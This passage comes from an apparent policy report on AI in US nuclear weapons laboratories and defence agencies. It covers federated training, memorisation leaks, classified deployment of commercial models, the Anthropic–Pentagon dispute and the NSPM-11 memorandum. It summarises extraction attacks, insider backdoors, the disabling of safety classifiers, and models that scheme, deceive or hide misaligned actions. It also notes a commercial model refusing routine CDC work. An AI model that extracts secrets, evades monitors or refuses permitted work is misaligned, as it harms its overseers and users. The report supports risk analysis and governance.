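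A plain average would have given 0.37 and made each page at the smallest laboratory six times as influential as a page at the largest. Carlson reports that the team used federated averaging for its larger models but does not say how it weighted the laboratories. When laboratories have unequal amounts of data, the weighting affects whose documents shape the model most.

The server ran NVFlare, NVIDIA's free software for federated training, and each site trained with Torchtitan, a library from Meta. Sandia and Los Alamos used NVIDIA H100 processors, while Livermore used AMD's MI300A, the processor in its El Capitan supercomputer. Memory was the first obstacle. At 16 bits per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model fills about 140 gigabytes, and averaging requires several copies at once on shared login machines. NVIDIA and the developers of two rival packages, Flower and APPFL, changed their software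 to handle this.

Carlson gives training times for the public papers under three arrangements.

| Base model | All papers in one place | Sandia's third only | Federated across three sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 20 hours | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 45 hours | 15 hours | 28 hours |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 38 hours | 12 hours | unfinished |

The 70-billion-parameter model finished sooner than the 8-billion one because it used far more processors. Federated runs were faster than training in one place because three sites worked at once, even though their times can include waiting in a queue. The laboratories tested on public papers in order to compare the quality of the resulting models, but the slides do not include that comparison. The nearest published evidence comes from a civilian project that Kotevska and colleagues also describe, in which four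 supercomputers jointly trained a chemistry model. That model made smaller prediction errors than any model trained at a single site.

Kotevska and colleagues report that after the public trials, the workflow moved to larger classified machines, including El Capitan, and trained models on proprietary data from all three laboratories.

### What weights can reveal

A model's weights can hold whole passages from its training documents as well as general patterns, so keeping the documents inside the laboratories is not enough to keep their contents secret. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and counted the next 50 as memorised if the model had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of reproducing them exactly. Most models had not memorised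 most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B, one of the base models in the laboratories' trials, had memorised a few almost completely. Given the first few words of the first Harry Potter novel, it could reproduce nearly the whole book.

A weapons report might appear only once in a small collection, unlike a famous novel, which is copied and quoted all over the internet. Studies of models given additional training are closer to the laboratories' situation. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) trained models of up to 70 billion parameters on small data sets. Memorisation rose steeply in the first few passes through the data, often before the models reached their best performance. A team that stops training when the model's answers are best may therefore stop too late to keep the data secret. The effect is not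 always large. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), two measures of memorisation rose by about 11 and 21 per cent between the first and last of three stages of continued training on one collection of text.

A language model is much more likely to reveal details that are repeated in its training data. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and phone numbers in training data between one and 50 times, then gave each model the text that preceded them. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the laboratories' trials, revealed at least half of the details that appeared ten times in its training data. Another model of about the same size revealed that share only when the details appeared 50 times. An important dimension or material might recur in hundreds of reports in a weapons laboratory's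 files.

Noor and colleagues also tested a defence, differentially private training, which limits how far one example can change the model's weights and adds random noise. None of their four models then revealed any planted detail, though some lost accuracy on ordinary tasks. The mathematical guarantee is weaker than that result. At the setting they used, it ensures only that one training example can make any outcome at most about 148 times more likely. The guarantee also weakens quickly when the same secret appears in many examples. Kotevska and colleagues mention related work that protects an institution's data as a whole rather than each record separately. That seems a better fit for a laboratory whose secrets are spread over thousands of files, but it normally requires more noise, which reduces accuracy further.

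Federated training does not reliably reduce memorisation. *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained across three participants with models trained on the combined data. In question answering, 2.9 per cent of prompts drew memorised text from the federated model, against 2.2 per cent from the model trained on the combined data. In summarisation, the federated model had the lower rate. Prompts from one participant's data sometimes drew out text from another's.

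Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*, tested whether one participant could learn another's secrets. Using a shared model trained on Chinese legal documents, a participant could recover up to 56.6 per cent of the personal details that only one other participant held. Names and birthdays are short and partly guessable, so this figure would overstate the risk to a long technical passage, but it is more relevant to a single number in a design.

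All these studies look for recognisable text, and small changes can hide it from a test. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 2 70B had essentially no chance of producing exactly but an 86 per cent chance of producing with at most five small edits. Even completely reworded weapons data would still be a disclosure, because the law protects the information itself, however it is worded. Sandia Lab News describes the aim of further research as a model that will not memorise the shared data "but still understand it". Such a model would not copy a laboratory's documents word for word, but it could still state a classified fact in its own words. Chandler is useful to a colleague at another laboratory because it transfers knowledge, and the same transfer to someone without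 a need to know would be a leak.

### Handling a model trained on classified data

Weights trained on classified data, including every intermediate copy, need the highest classification of anything in that data. Federated training makes many such copies. If three laboratories each send and receive the weights once per round, eight rounds require 48 transfers. For a 70-billion-parameter model, that is nearly seven terabytes before compression, and all of it needs links, storage and staff approved for the data.

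The averaged model can also be more sensitive than any one laboratory's documents. Under US classification rules, a collection of unclassified facts can be classified if together they reveal something new. A model that has learned from all three laboratories' documents could make such a connection for a user, even if no document states it.

Lowering the model's classification later would be difficult. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes the authority of the Energy Department's director of declassification to determine whether data count as Restricted Data. A reviewer can black out paragraphs in a report but not parts of the model, because nobody knows what each of its 70 billion numbers means. Removing a document from the model would be nearly as hard. If Los Alamos found that it had included a file by mistake, the reliable remedy would be to retrain from a copy of the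 model saved before that file was used. All three laboratories would also have to delete the later versions.

Chandler's classification is not public. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in the NNSA programme that paid for it, told Sandia Lab News that the agency needs to train and regularly retrain models on its classified data. Kotevska and colleagues confirm the use of classified machines but call the data "proprietary", which could mean classified or only commercially sensitive. Either way, models trained on those machines are probably handled as classified. The Secret/Restricted Data cloud service that NNSA opened in June 2026 would be an obvious place to run such a model, although the announcement does not mention Chandler.

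### Who approves and tests Chandler

The known agreement behind Chandler is a memorandum of understanding among the executives who run the computing programme at the three laboratories. Jen Gaudioso, who directs the programme at Sandia, told Sandia Lab News that the memorandum combines the rules for managing data and transferring weights in one document. Its signatories are therefore responsible for both the model's delivery and the terms for sharing it. This is a sensible way to get three contractors to cooperate quickly, but it is not independent review. Neither the memorandum's text nor any approval by NNSA headquarters is public.

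Each laboratory has some power to stop the project. Its own computers open the connection to the server, so it can refuse to take part in the next round. But it cannot withdraw what it has already contributed, because the other two laboratories hold the averaged weights.

Sandia Lab News reports that researchers checked the final model for output quality. The project also aims to create a common framework for sharing and evaluating models. Kotevska and colleagues add that "release reviews" and other controls manage the remaining risk of sharing weights between the three sites, but they do not identify the reviewers or their criteria. Their paper recommends that any such project list the attacks it must guard against, justify each protection against them, and check the model and its outputs before release. They acknowledge that nobody has validated a method for measuring leakage from shared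 weights on deployed systems of this scale, so even a diligent laboratory would have had to rely partly on judgement.

The laboratories have not published Chandler's size, the full extent of its data, its scores or its number of users. They also have not published tests for memorisation, dangerous capabilities or unintended behaviour, or named anyone outside the project who reviewed the model or can suspend it. They may have done all of this in classified form. The description of memorisation as a subject for further research suggests that the team did not consider the problem solved in December 2025. Of the six expectations of a frontier developer, only the protection of weights is well supported by public evidence.

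### Which frontier risks apply

The most serious plausible risk from Chandler now is that it will disclose weapons information, since even a weak model can repeat a design detail. A foreign service stealing the weights would do far more harm than a cleared employee using the model to learn things outside their own work. The employee is more likely to go unnoticed, though, because asking the model questions is part of the job.

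Designers might also trust a wrong answer. Language models can write fluently about subjects they have barely learned, and 150 million tokens is little training data for a field as specialised as warhead engineering. Federated training makes answers harder to check. A user can read the source when a model looks up a document, but a Sandia engineer may not be allowed to see the Livermore file from which Chandler learned something. Carlson reports that the team got better performance, at much greater cost, from reinforcement learning in which a second language model graded the answers. A grader without access to the original documents could reward an answer for sounding right. Weapon certification would give people later chances to catch an error, and there is no public evidence of how much designers rely on the model.

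Someone inside a laboratory could also corrupt the training data. Hu and colleagues list backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, among the known threats to federated training. The laboratories can cooperate because each keeps its documents private, but this also prevents them from inspecting the documents the others use. Such sabotage is less likely than theft because it requires a cleared insider with technical skill, but ordinary quality tests would probably miss it.

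Scheming, autonomous hacking and evasion of control require much greater capability than Chandler has. By the usual estimate, Meta used about 6 × 10^24 computing operations to train Llama 3.1 70B, a sixteenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Training it further on two passes over the public papers would add less than a thousandth of that. A model at this level could still write something deceptive, but it is very unlikely to pursue a hidden plan for weeks without its operators noticing. Carlson also says the models are text-only for now, and no public account describes Chandler controlling other software.

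Both limits could change without a new project. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that models with authorised access to classified documents and networks could damage national security through misaligned actions and try to hide them. Sandia is already experimenting with the kind of access that would make this more plausible. In May it presented its federated models and, in a separate demonstration, language models that call software functions, according to Sandia Lab News' *Sandia showcases trusted AI solutions at AI+ Expo* (2026). The training library also works with the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and the team could switch to a more capable base model while keeping the same data and much of the software. The laboratories have not said whether their memorandum would require new safety tests before a switch.

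## Commercial models running on classified networks

While the three weapons laboratories were adapting openly published models for Chandler, Los Alamos also brought in a much stronger commercial model. The laboratory announced on 28 August 2025 that o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model, was running on its Venado supercomputer (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before they answer.

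Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI had announced their agreement in January. The laboratory would install OpenAI's newest models on Venado, move the machine to a classified network, and share it with researchers from Livermore and Sandia. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* adds that Microsoft would help with the deployment. Los Alamos had already worked with OpenAI on safety projects and had assessed the reasoning of an earlier model, o1.

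Venado opened in 2024 with 2,560 NVIDIA chips suited to both simulation and AI, and ranked 19th in the world when the models went live. It spent its first year on open research into materials, disease and power grids, but according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), the plan had always been to move it to the secure network. NNSA (2025) gives two examples of Venado's classified work: studying how plutonium ages, which affects how long warheads last, and "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats". NNSA does not mention warhead design, but it also lists "other pressing national security research areas", which could include almost anything the laboratories do.

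Both 2025 announcements include a promise of OpenAI's latest models, so someone has to bring new weights onto the classified network each time OpenAI releases a better model. Neither announcement covers who tests the new version or who decides to install it.

### Company safeguards on a closed network

On its public service, a company can filter requests, watch for misuse, and replace or withdraw a model at any time. It also trains the model to refuse some requests. Only this trained behaviour is stored in the weights and moves with them to a classified network. The model runs there without the other safeguards unless someone rebuilds them.

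The most detailed public evidence about commercial models on classified networks comes from Anthropic's 2026 lawsuit against the Pentagon. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes Claude Gov, a line of models for national security users that the Pentagon began using in March 2025. Much of the technical account comes from Anthropic's head of public sector sales and services, but the government did not rebut it and relied on part of it. Other companies host the model, and *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) identifies Palantir and Amazon Web Services as the firms whose platforms put Claude on classified networks.

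OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives some terms of a different arrangement, which covers classified work in the cloud. "Department of War" is the administration's name for the Pentagon. The table compares who holds each safeguard under the two arrangements and on Venado.

| Safeguard | Claude Gov at the Pentagon | OpenAI's 2026 Pentagon terms | OpenAI's model on Venado |
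|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of use | software records risk scores that Anthropic cannot read | OpenAI | not public |
| Filters outside the model | Anthropic's monitor cannot block anything | OpenAI | not public |
| Updates | Anthropic trains new models; the Pentagon and cloud providers test them | OpenAI updates the filters; approval of new models is not public | not public |
| Incident reports | not public | not public | not public |
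| Power to withdraw | the Pentagon | OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks it | not public; Los Alamos runs the machine |

Claude Gov's risk scores are useful only if someone in government reads them and can act on them, and whether anyone does is not public. Anthropic cannot see the prompts, so it has no technical means to enforce its usage policy for the Pentagon and relies on the customer's promise to follow it.

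Government users have good reasons to want weaker filters. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic and its partners had to adjust the service to suit the agency's work. A weapons laboratory would have this problem constantly, since a routine question about plutonium can look like an attempt to build a bomb. But if the laboratory relaxes the filters, its supervisors have to catch employees who ask for things outside their jobs.

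A Claude model deployed on a classified network is static, and Anthropic cannot alter it. This helps testers, because the model they approved stays the same. But a flaw found later remains until someone installs a replacement, whereas Anthropic could add a filter to a public service at once.

Incident reporting may suffer most. Anthropic investigated its models' break-ins by searching its own records. It cannot see Pentagon prompts, so it would learn of a similar incident there only if the Pentagon or a contractor told it. Developers also need to warn the government about problems they find. If OpenAI found that a model on its public service could deceive its users, Los Alamos would need to know whether Venado was running the same model. OpenAI's published terms do not mention either kind of report.

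Anthropic also cannot shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The company can decline to supply the next version, although the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 now restricts vendor shut-offs. The government therefore holds most of the power to stop a model quickly on its own machines. Los Alamos could presumably switch off the model on Venado, and NNSA could order the lab to do so, but neither has published what would lead it to act.

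### OpenAI's terms compared with Venado

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026 and published extracts the next day. The Pentagon may use its models for "all lawful purposes", subject to limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI runs a "safety stack" that includes classifiers, which are smaller models that flag forbidden uses. It does not supply models without safety training or with "guardrails off". OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the government. Amendments on 2 March added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance and excluded the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, unless they sign a new agreement.

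The terms also restrict deployment to the cloud. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, so a cloud model could not power one. This seems right for a drone that has lost its radio link, but less so for slower decisions such as choosing targets, which a remote model could help make. The contract bars the model from independently directing weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract locks in those rules as they stood at signing, so a later change of policy would not loosen the limit.

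Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in a memo to staff. OpenAI replied that other companies relied mainly on usage policies in their national security work. The court record supports this, at least for Claude Gov, because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its limits. Whether OpenAI's system works better depends on how much its cleared staff can see, which is not public.

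The Pentagon's agreement does not bind NNSA, which belongs to the Energy Department and made its own arrangement a year earlier. OpenAI's classifiers could run on Venado beside the model, with cleared employees reading the alerts. But Los Alamos controls the machine, and an operator with enough access could disable the classifiers or change what they flag. OpenAI says its cloud arrangement lets it verify independently that the Pentagon respects the company's limits. On Venado, OpenAI would depend much more on what the laboratory allowed it to see. Even if the same limits applied there, they would not cover the design of nuclear weapons.

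### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Pentagon had been negotiating since autumn 2025 over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's internal AI portal. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include that permission. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

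The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. Hegseth pointed out that the arms maker Raytheon does not dictate how the military uses its missiles, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time for any exception to its limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a vendor's control over lawful uses creates operational uncertainty. A commander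 could reasonably worry about this even if the vendor never interfered.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and forbade military contractors to do any business with it. The order also reached the weapons programme, where NNSA told its teams to pause NNSA-funded work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. In early March Hegseth formalised the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

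In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for protected speech and denied it fair process, and that Hegseth had misapplied a law aimed at covert sabotage by adversaries. She left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers through its normal procedures.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the reasoning. The judges held, by two votes to one, that the 2018 law covers the risk that anyone might manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. They accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude when it trains each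 new version, and wrote that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered deceptive subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In November, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. Officials had told the Times in August that the Pentagon had replaced Claude on nearly all the military systems that had used it. The NSA was still testing Anthropic's Mythos "experimentally", and the Air Force had told contractors that they did not have to remove the company's products for now.

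The appeals ruling could also affect what other vendors build. The majority treated a company's influence over the next version of its model as a security risk, but training is how a company teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. A vendor that fears losing military contracts may train fewer limits into the models it supplies and be slower to ask how its customer is using them.

### Checks before deployment

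Before approving each new Claude model for operational use, the Pentagon and the cloud providers ran security tests and their own evaluations. They gave the model prompts resembling real work and compared its behaviour with that of other models and of people. Anthropic answered their questions but did not run or supervise the tests. Nobody has publicly documented a similar independent review for Chandler or Venado. However, the Claude results are not public, and the court's description of the testing does not mention tests for scheming.

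Such tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions, and tests for scheming face much the same problem. In the memorandum justifying the designation, Michael warned that Claude was a "black box" that might hide biases or backdoors, but the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box AI model. Excluding one supplier therefore leaves the same problem in the models that replace Claude.

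GenAI.mil shows in more detail how the Pentagon prepares a commercial model. The portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and handles controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Work on a separate military version of ChatGPT began in February 2026 and took at least several months. A former defence official called the process "arduous" in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's networks, builds the environment around the model. The NSA then looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out. Checking whether the model could get out goes beyond ordinary computer security and directly concerns the risk of losing control of a model.

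A Pentagon official told the Times of a much faster timetable, in which the department integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Both accounts may be true if officials spend months approving an environment and then swap in new versions quickly. Four days may be enough to confirm that a new model works and that the environment still contains it, but it is very little time to find out whether the model behaves differently from the last one. The Pentagon would therefore have to rely heavily on Google's own tests.

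### Vendors training on classified data

The Pentagon also plans to have AI companies train military versions of their models on classified information, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. The training would take place in a data centre approved for classified projects. The Pentagon would remain the sole owner of the data, and company employees would see it only rarely, and only with the right clearance. OpenAI and xAI were the likely participants.

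Many agencies now keep their files outside the model and let it look up only what each user is allowed to read. German describes an analyst who asks about warships in the Persian Gulf. The software finds the relevant passages in a library limited to that analyst's work and passes them to a commercial model on a secure server. The model uses them to write an answer, and the system often erases the exchange when the session ends.

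Training a model on the files would remove the limits on who can see what they contain. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told German that an Iraq specialist could then ask the model for the real names of agents in Asia. Raymond's company prepares documents for the look-up method, so he has a commercial interest in the comparison. Still, researchers found memorisation in one of the base models tried for Chandler, which supports his concern. The Pentagon could train a separate copy for each group of users, but then someone would have to test every copy.

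The plan could also make faults harder to trace. If a military version began giving strange answers, a company engineer without access to the training files might not be able to find the cause.

### When an adapted model needs new tests

The government can become responsible for an adapted model before owning it. OpenAI may still own the weights on Venado, and a copy trained on military files could contain both a company's trade secrets and the Pentagon's classified information. For safety, ownership matters less than whether the vendor can still examine and correct the model. Once the vendor can do neither without the government's permission, the government is in effect the developer and should take on a developer's duty to test.

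By that standard, OpenAI and the laboratory share responsibility for an unchanged o3 on Venado. The laboratory takes on more of it if it removes a filter or lets the model operate simulation software, because the same weights can then do things that OpenAI never tested. It takes on still more if it trains the model further, because OpenAI's promise to supply only safety-trained models does not cover what a customer does to them afterwards.

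The agency that orders the adaptation should therefore be required to have the result tested before use. The vendor could provide its safety tests and the original model's scores, and the agency could run the same tests on the new version. A drop in refusals might be intended, but a rise in hacking ability or deception probably would not be. Vendor staff with security clearances could help interpret the results. Officials outside the project should make the final decision, since a team that has spent months training a model has a reason to accept it. No one is assigned any of these tasks in the published accounts of the Pentagon's plan.

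Companies have some reason to resist sharing safety tests, because a test loses value if its questions leak and future models train on them. Agencies could object that repeating every test after every small change would leave them with outdated models. A workable rule would require full tests after any further training or a change of base model, and narrower tests when a laboratory connects new tools or widens access.

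Even this would be expensive, because the agency would have to repeat both the classified training and the tests each time a vendor released a better base model. Otherwise, it would have to keep using the older adapted version, which would fall steadily behind the commercial models that the Pentagon says it can install within days.

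## The 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security agencies

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. It sets the main federal policy for AI in the military, the intelligence agencies and the nuclear weapons programme. As a presidential order to the executive branch, it binds agencies without a vote in Congress, but gives nobody outside the government a right to enforce it in court. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), the memorandum's full text, is addressed to the Secretary of Energy, among others, and covers every agency that develops or uses national security systems. It therefore applies to NNSA, and can reach the three weapons laboratories through the Secretary's orders and the laboratories' contracts.

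The memorandum is mostly about getting commercial AI into government quickly. Some of its provisions also apply to models that agencies train or adapt themselves, but the memorandum cancelled earlier rules that covered these models in more detail.

### Permission to build models

Section 2(b) directs agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers. Where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable, they may use a customised version or develop AI internally. Chandler easily fits these terms, since the laboratories started from openly published weights and trained on documents that could not leave their networks. A weapons laboratory can nearly always cite security limits, so the condition will rarely stop a project. The memorandum does not require anyone to approve the decision to build and sets no separate tests for models built this way.

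Agencies must also make such technologies available across the national security agencies "where possible". To help with this, the Energy Department, the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA had until 3 October to start joint exchanges for data and models. Sharing saves money, and a second agency may find faults that the builder missed. But sharing a model trained on weapons data would make the need-to-know rule harder to enforce, and an intelligence agency might use a Sandia model for work that Sandia never tested it on. The memorandum does not specify whether the builder or the borrower should test for the new use, though a laboratory could cite "where possible" as grounds for refusing to share.

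The Secretary of Energy must also develop national security uses of AI through the Genesis Mission, whose founding order requires no tests for dangerous capabilities.

### Four required properties

Under the assurance pillar, agencies must ensure that all the AI they adopt is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". An engineer can specify what a surrogate model must do, such as match a full simulation to within one per cent. But there is no complete list of right answers for a language model that answers open questions about warheads, and its test results depend heavily on who writes the questions.

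Robustness means that a system maintains its level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones it was not intended for. Neither robustness nor reliability measures harm, so a model that accurately explained weapon design to everyone who asked could pass tests of both.

The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues given objectives, which is the closest it comes to what AI researchers call alignment. The wording seems to call for changing the model itself, since a filter around a model does not change its internal behaviour. But a developer can train a model toward an objective without knowing whether the model has adopted it, so a scheming model could appear well steered.

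Controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. That presumably includes switching the system off, which a laboratory can already do on its own network. The memorandum does not give a particular person the duty to intervene.

Agencies must also use testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) to protect confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability. Confidentiality should cover the most serious plausible risk from Chandler, that it repeats weapons information. The public text does not mention scheming or autonomous hacking, although tests of steerability and controllability could cover both. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, interprets the standard generously in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. He takes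 it to mean that a system is secure, tested before deployment, monitored in use and "severable the moment it goes wrong". He adds that the standard is only as good as the means of verifying it.

The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", but the term appears nowhere else in the public text. The definition includes degraded performance, lost data and data that spill onto the wrong network, so it would cover a leak from Chandler. It would cover a model that did its job well while breaking into a neighbouring system only if officials counted the break-in as a technical malfunction.

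### The ban on vendor shut-offs

The memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. It makes an exception for "Federal Government knowledge and approval", but the grammar doesn't make clear whether the exception covers only modifications. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum applies it to shut-offs as well, so a vendor could presumably still disable a faulty model if officials agreed.

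The ban changes little on an isolated network, because Anthropic already could not alter or switch off a Claude model that the Pentagon had deployed. It matters more for OpenAI's cloud agreement with the Pentagon, under which the company runs and updates its own filters. A stricter filter might block requests that used to work, and an official could call that degrading the system. Safety fixes would then have to wait for approval unless the contract approved certain kinds in advance.

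The ban is based on the Pentagon's worry that a supplier could disrupt lawful operations. To support the ban, the memorandum directs agencies to use several vendors and, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year and must notify two White House advisers of each one within 30 days.

In the other half of the same publication, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, refers to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon and asks how the country benefits from losing a leading AI company's technology and talent. Officials could answer that the exceptions let an agency keep a supplier it needs. The larger effect on safety is that the government becomes the only party able to stop a model, so someone in government needs to be responsible for doing so.

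The ban also creates a problem for laboratories run by contractors. The Honeywell subsidiary that runs Sandia is a commercial entity, so the ban, read literally, could prevent Sandia's managers from switching off a model the military had come to depend on, even if their own staff saw it misbehaving. The drafters almost certainly had software vendors in mind, and NNSA could solve the problem by approving emergency shutdowns in the laboratory's contract. Without such a clause, managers would have a reason to hesitate before shutting down a misbehaving model.

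### Accountability through the chain of command

The accountability pillar bars national security agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. It makes commanders, directors and agency heads responsible for ensuring that their organisations meet "these obligations", which in context means duties about speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. Responsibility for a model that leaks a design or deceives its operators therefore has to come from the assurance pillar or from an official's ordinary duties.

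Horowitz supports this emphasis on command, which experts from both parties have recommended for years. If one official clearly answers for a system, a failure is harder to blame on the software or a committee. A Pentagon official similarly told the news outlet NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use rests with the human operator and the chain of command (NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

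Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September questioned whether that is enough. They said human approval may not ensure control when AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Weapons laboratories have more time, but the Secretary of Energy, who is already accountable for what they do with Chandler, depends on them for evidence about it. Without independent evidence, the Secretary's accountability mainly determines whom to blame after something goes wrong.

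### What the memorandum replaced

NSPM-11 rescinded the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25, 2024) "and associated guidance". That guidance almost certainly includes the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which the Biden administration issued with NSM-25 in October 2024.

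The framework covered AI that the government, or others on its behalf, developed, used or bought as part of a national security system, so it applied to contractor-operated laboratories. Basic and applied research was exempt unless it aimed to develop a particular application for the agency. Chandler was meant to support nuclear deterrence, so the framework would probably have covered it, although the laboratories could have argued that a prototype was still research.

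An agency first had to check whether a use fell into one of nine prohibited categories. These included tracking people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, and estimating civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight. Agencies also could not remove a human from actions critical to the President's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 has no public equivalent of this nuclear rule, though other policies could still require a human in those actions. According to NOTUS, the Senate's defence bill would bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon.

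The agency then had to decide whether a permitted use was high impact, meaning that AI output served as a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, safety or rights. One listed example was designing or testing nuclear, chemical or biological devices that someone might "unintentionally" make weaponisable. That wording fits warhead design poorly, because warheads are meant to be weapons. The general definition would still have covered a designer who relied mainly on a model's answer for a decision about warhead safety.

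For high-impact uses, agencies had to assess the risks and benefits in writing, check the quality of the data, and test the system in realistic conditions. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system. As far as practicable, someone not directly involved in development also had to evaluate it. That person could be the agency's own Chief AI Officer, so the rule did not require a reviewer from outside the agency. After deployment, the agency had to monitor the system and give staff a protected way to report unsafe behaviour.

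The Chief AI Officer could waive any of these practices for a particular system for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. Each waiver needed a written reason and had to go to the department head and the national security adviser within three days. Departments also had to publish the number of waivers every year, so even a waiver for a secret programme could have been included in a public total.

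| | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11's public text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | nine categories | censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance | mostly dropped |
| High-impact uses | definition and examples | none | dropped |
| Testing before use | detailed practices for high-impact uses | general duty for all adopted AI | replaced |
| Reviewer outside the project team | where practicable | none | dropped |
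| Inventory of high-impact AI uses | yearly | none | dropped |
| Waivers | from safety practices | from ending vendor contracts | replaced |
| Protection for staff who report problems | required | none | dropped |
| Staff training | required | required, with a new curriculum | kept |
| Responsibility in the chain of command | required | required | kept |

The framework also had weaknesses. It governed uses of AI, so a laboratory could train a very capable model without having to assess it until someone planned a high-impact use. It also told agencies to begin the practices within 180 days. That deadline fell in April 2025, three months into an administration that later canceled them. It is unclear how far the laboratories followed the practices.

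NSM-25 dealt with capabilities separately. It directed the Energy Department, acting mainly through NNSA, to build classified tests of whether models could increase nuclear and radiological risks. Testers were to examine a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it, both as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, and to report to the President every year. The memorandum also called for a quick, secure way to transfer models, including US government models, to the testing facilities. NNSA could therefore have tested Chandler there, though it had paid for the model itself. NSPM-11 does not repeat these instructions. Executive Order 14409 now provides for classified testing, but of company models.

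### The follow-up documents

NSPM-11 left much of the detail to later documents. The public status of most of them is uncertain.

| Document | Responsible | Due in 2026 | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director | 3 September | unclear |
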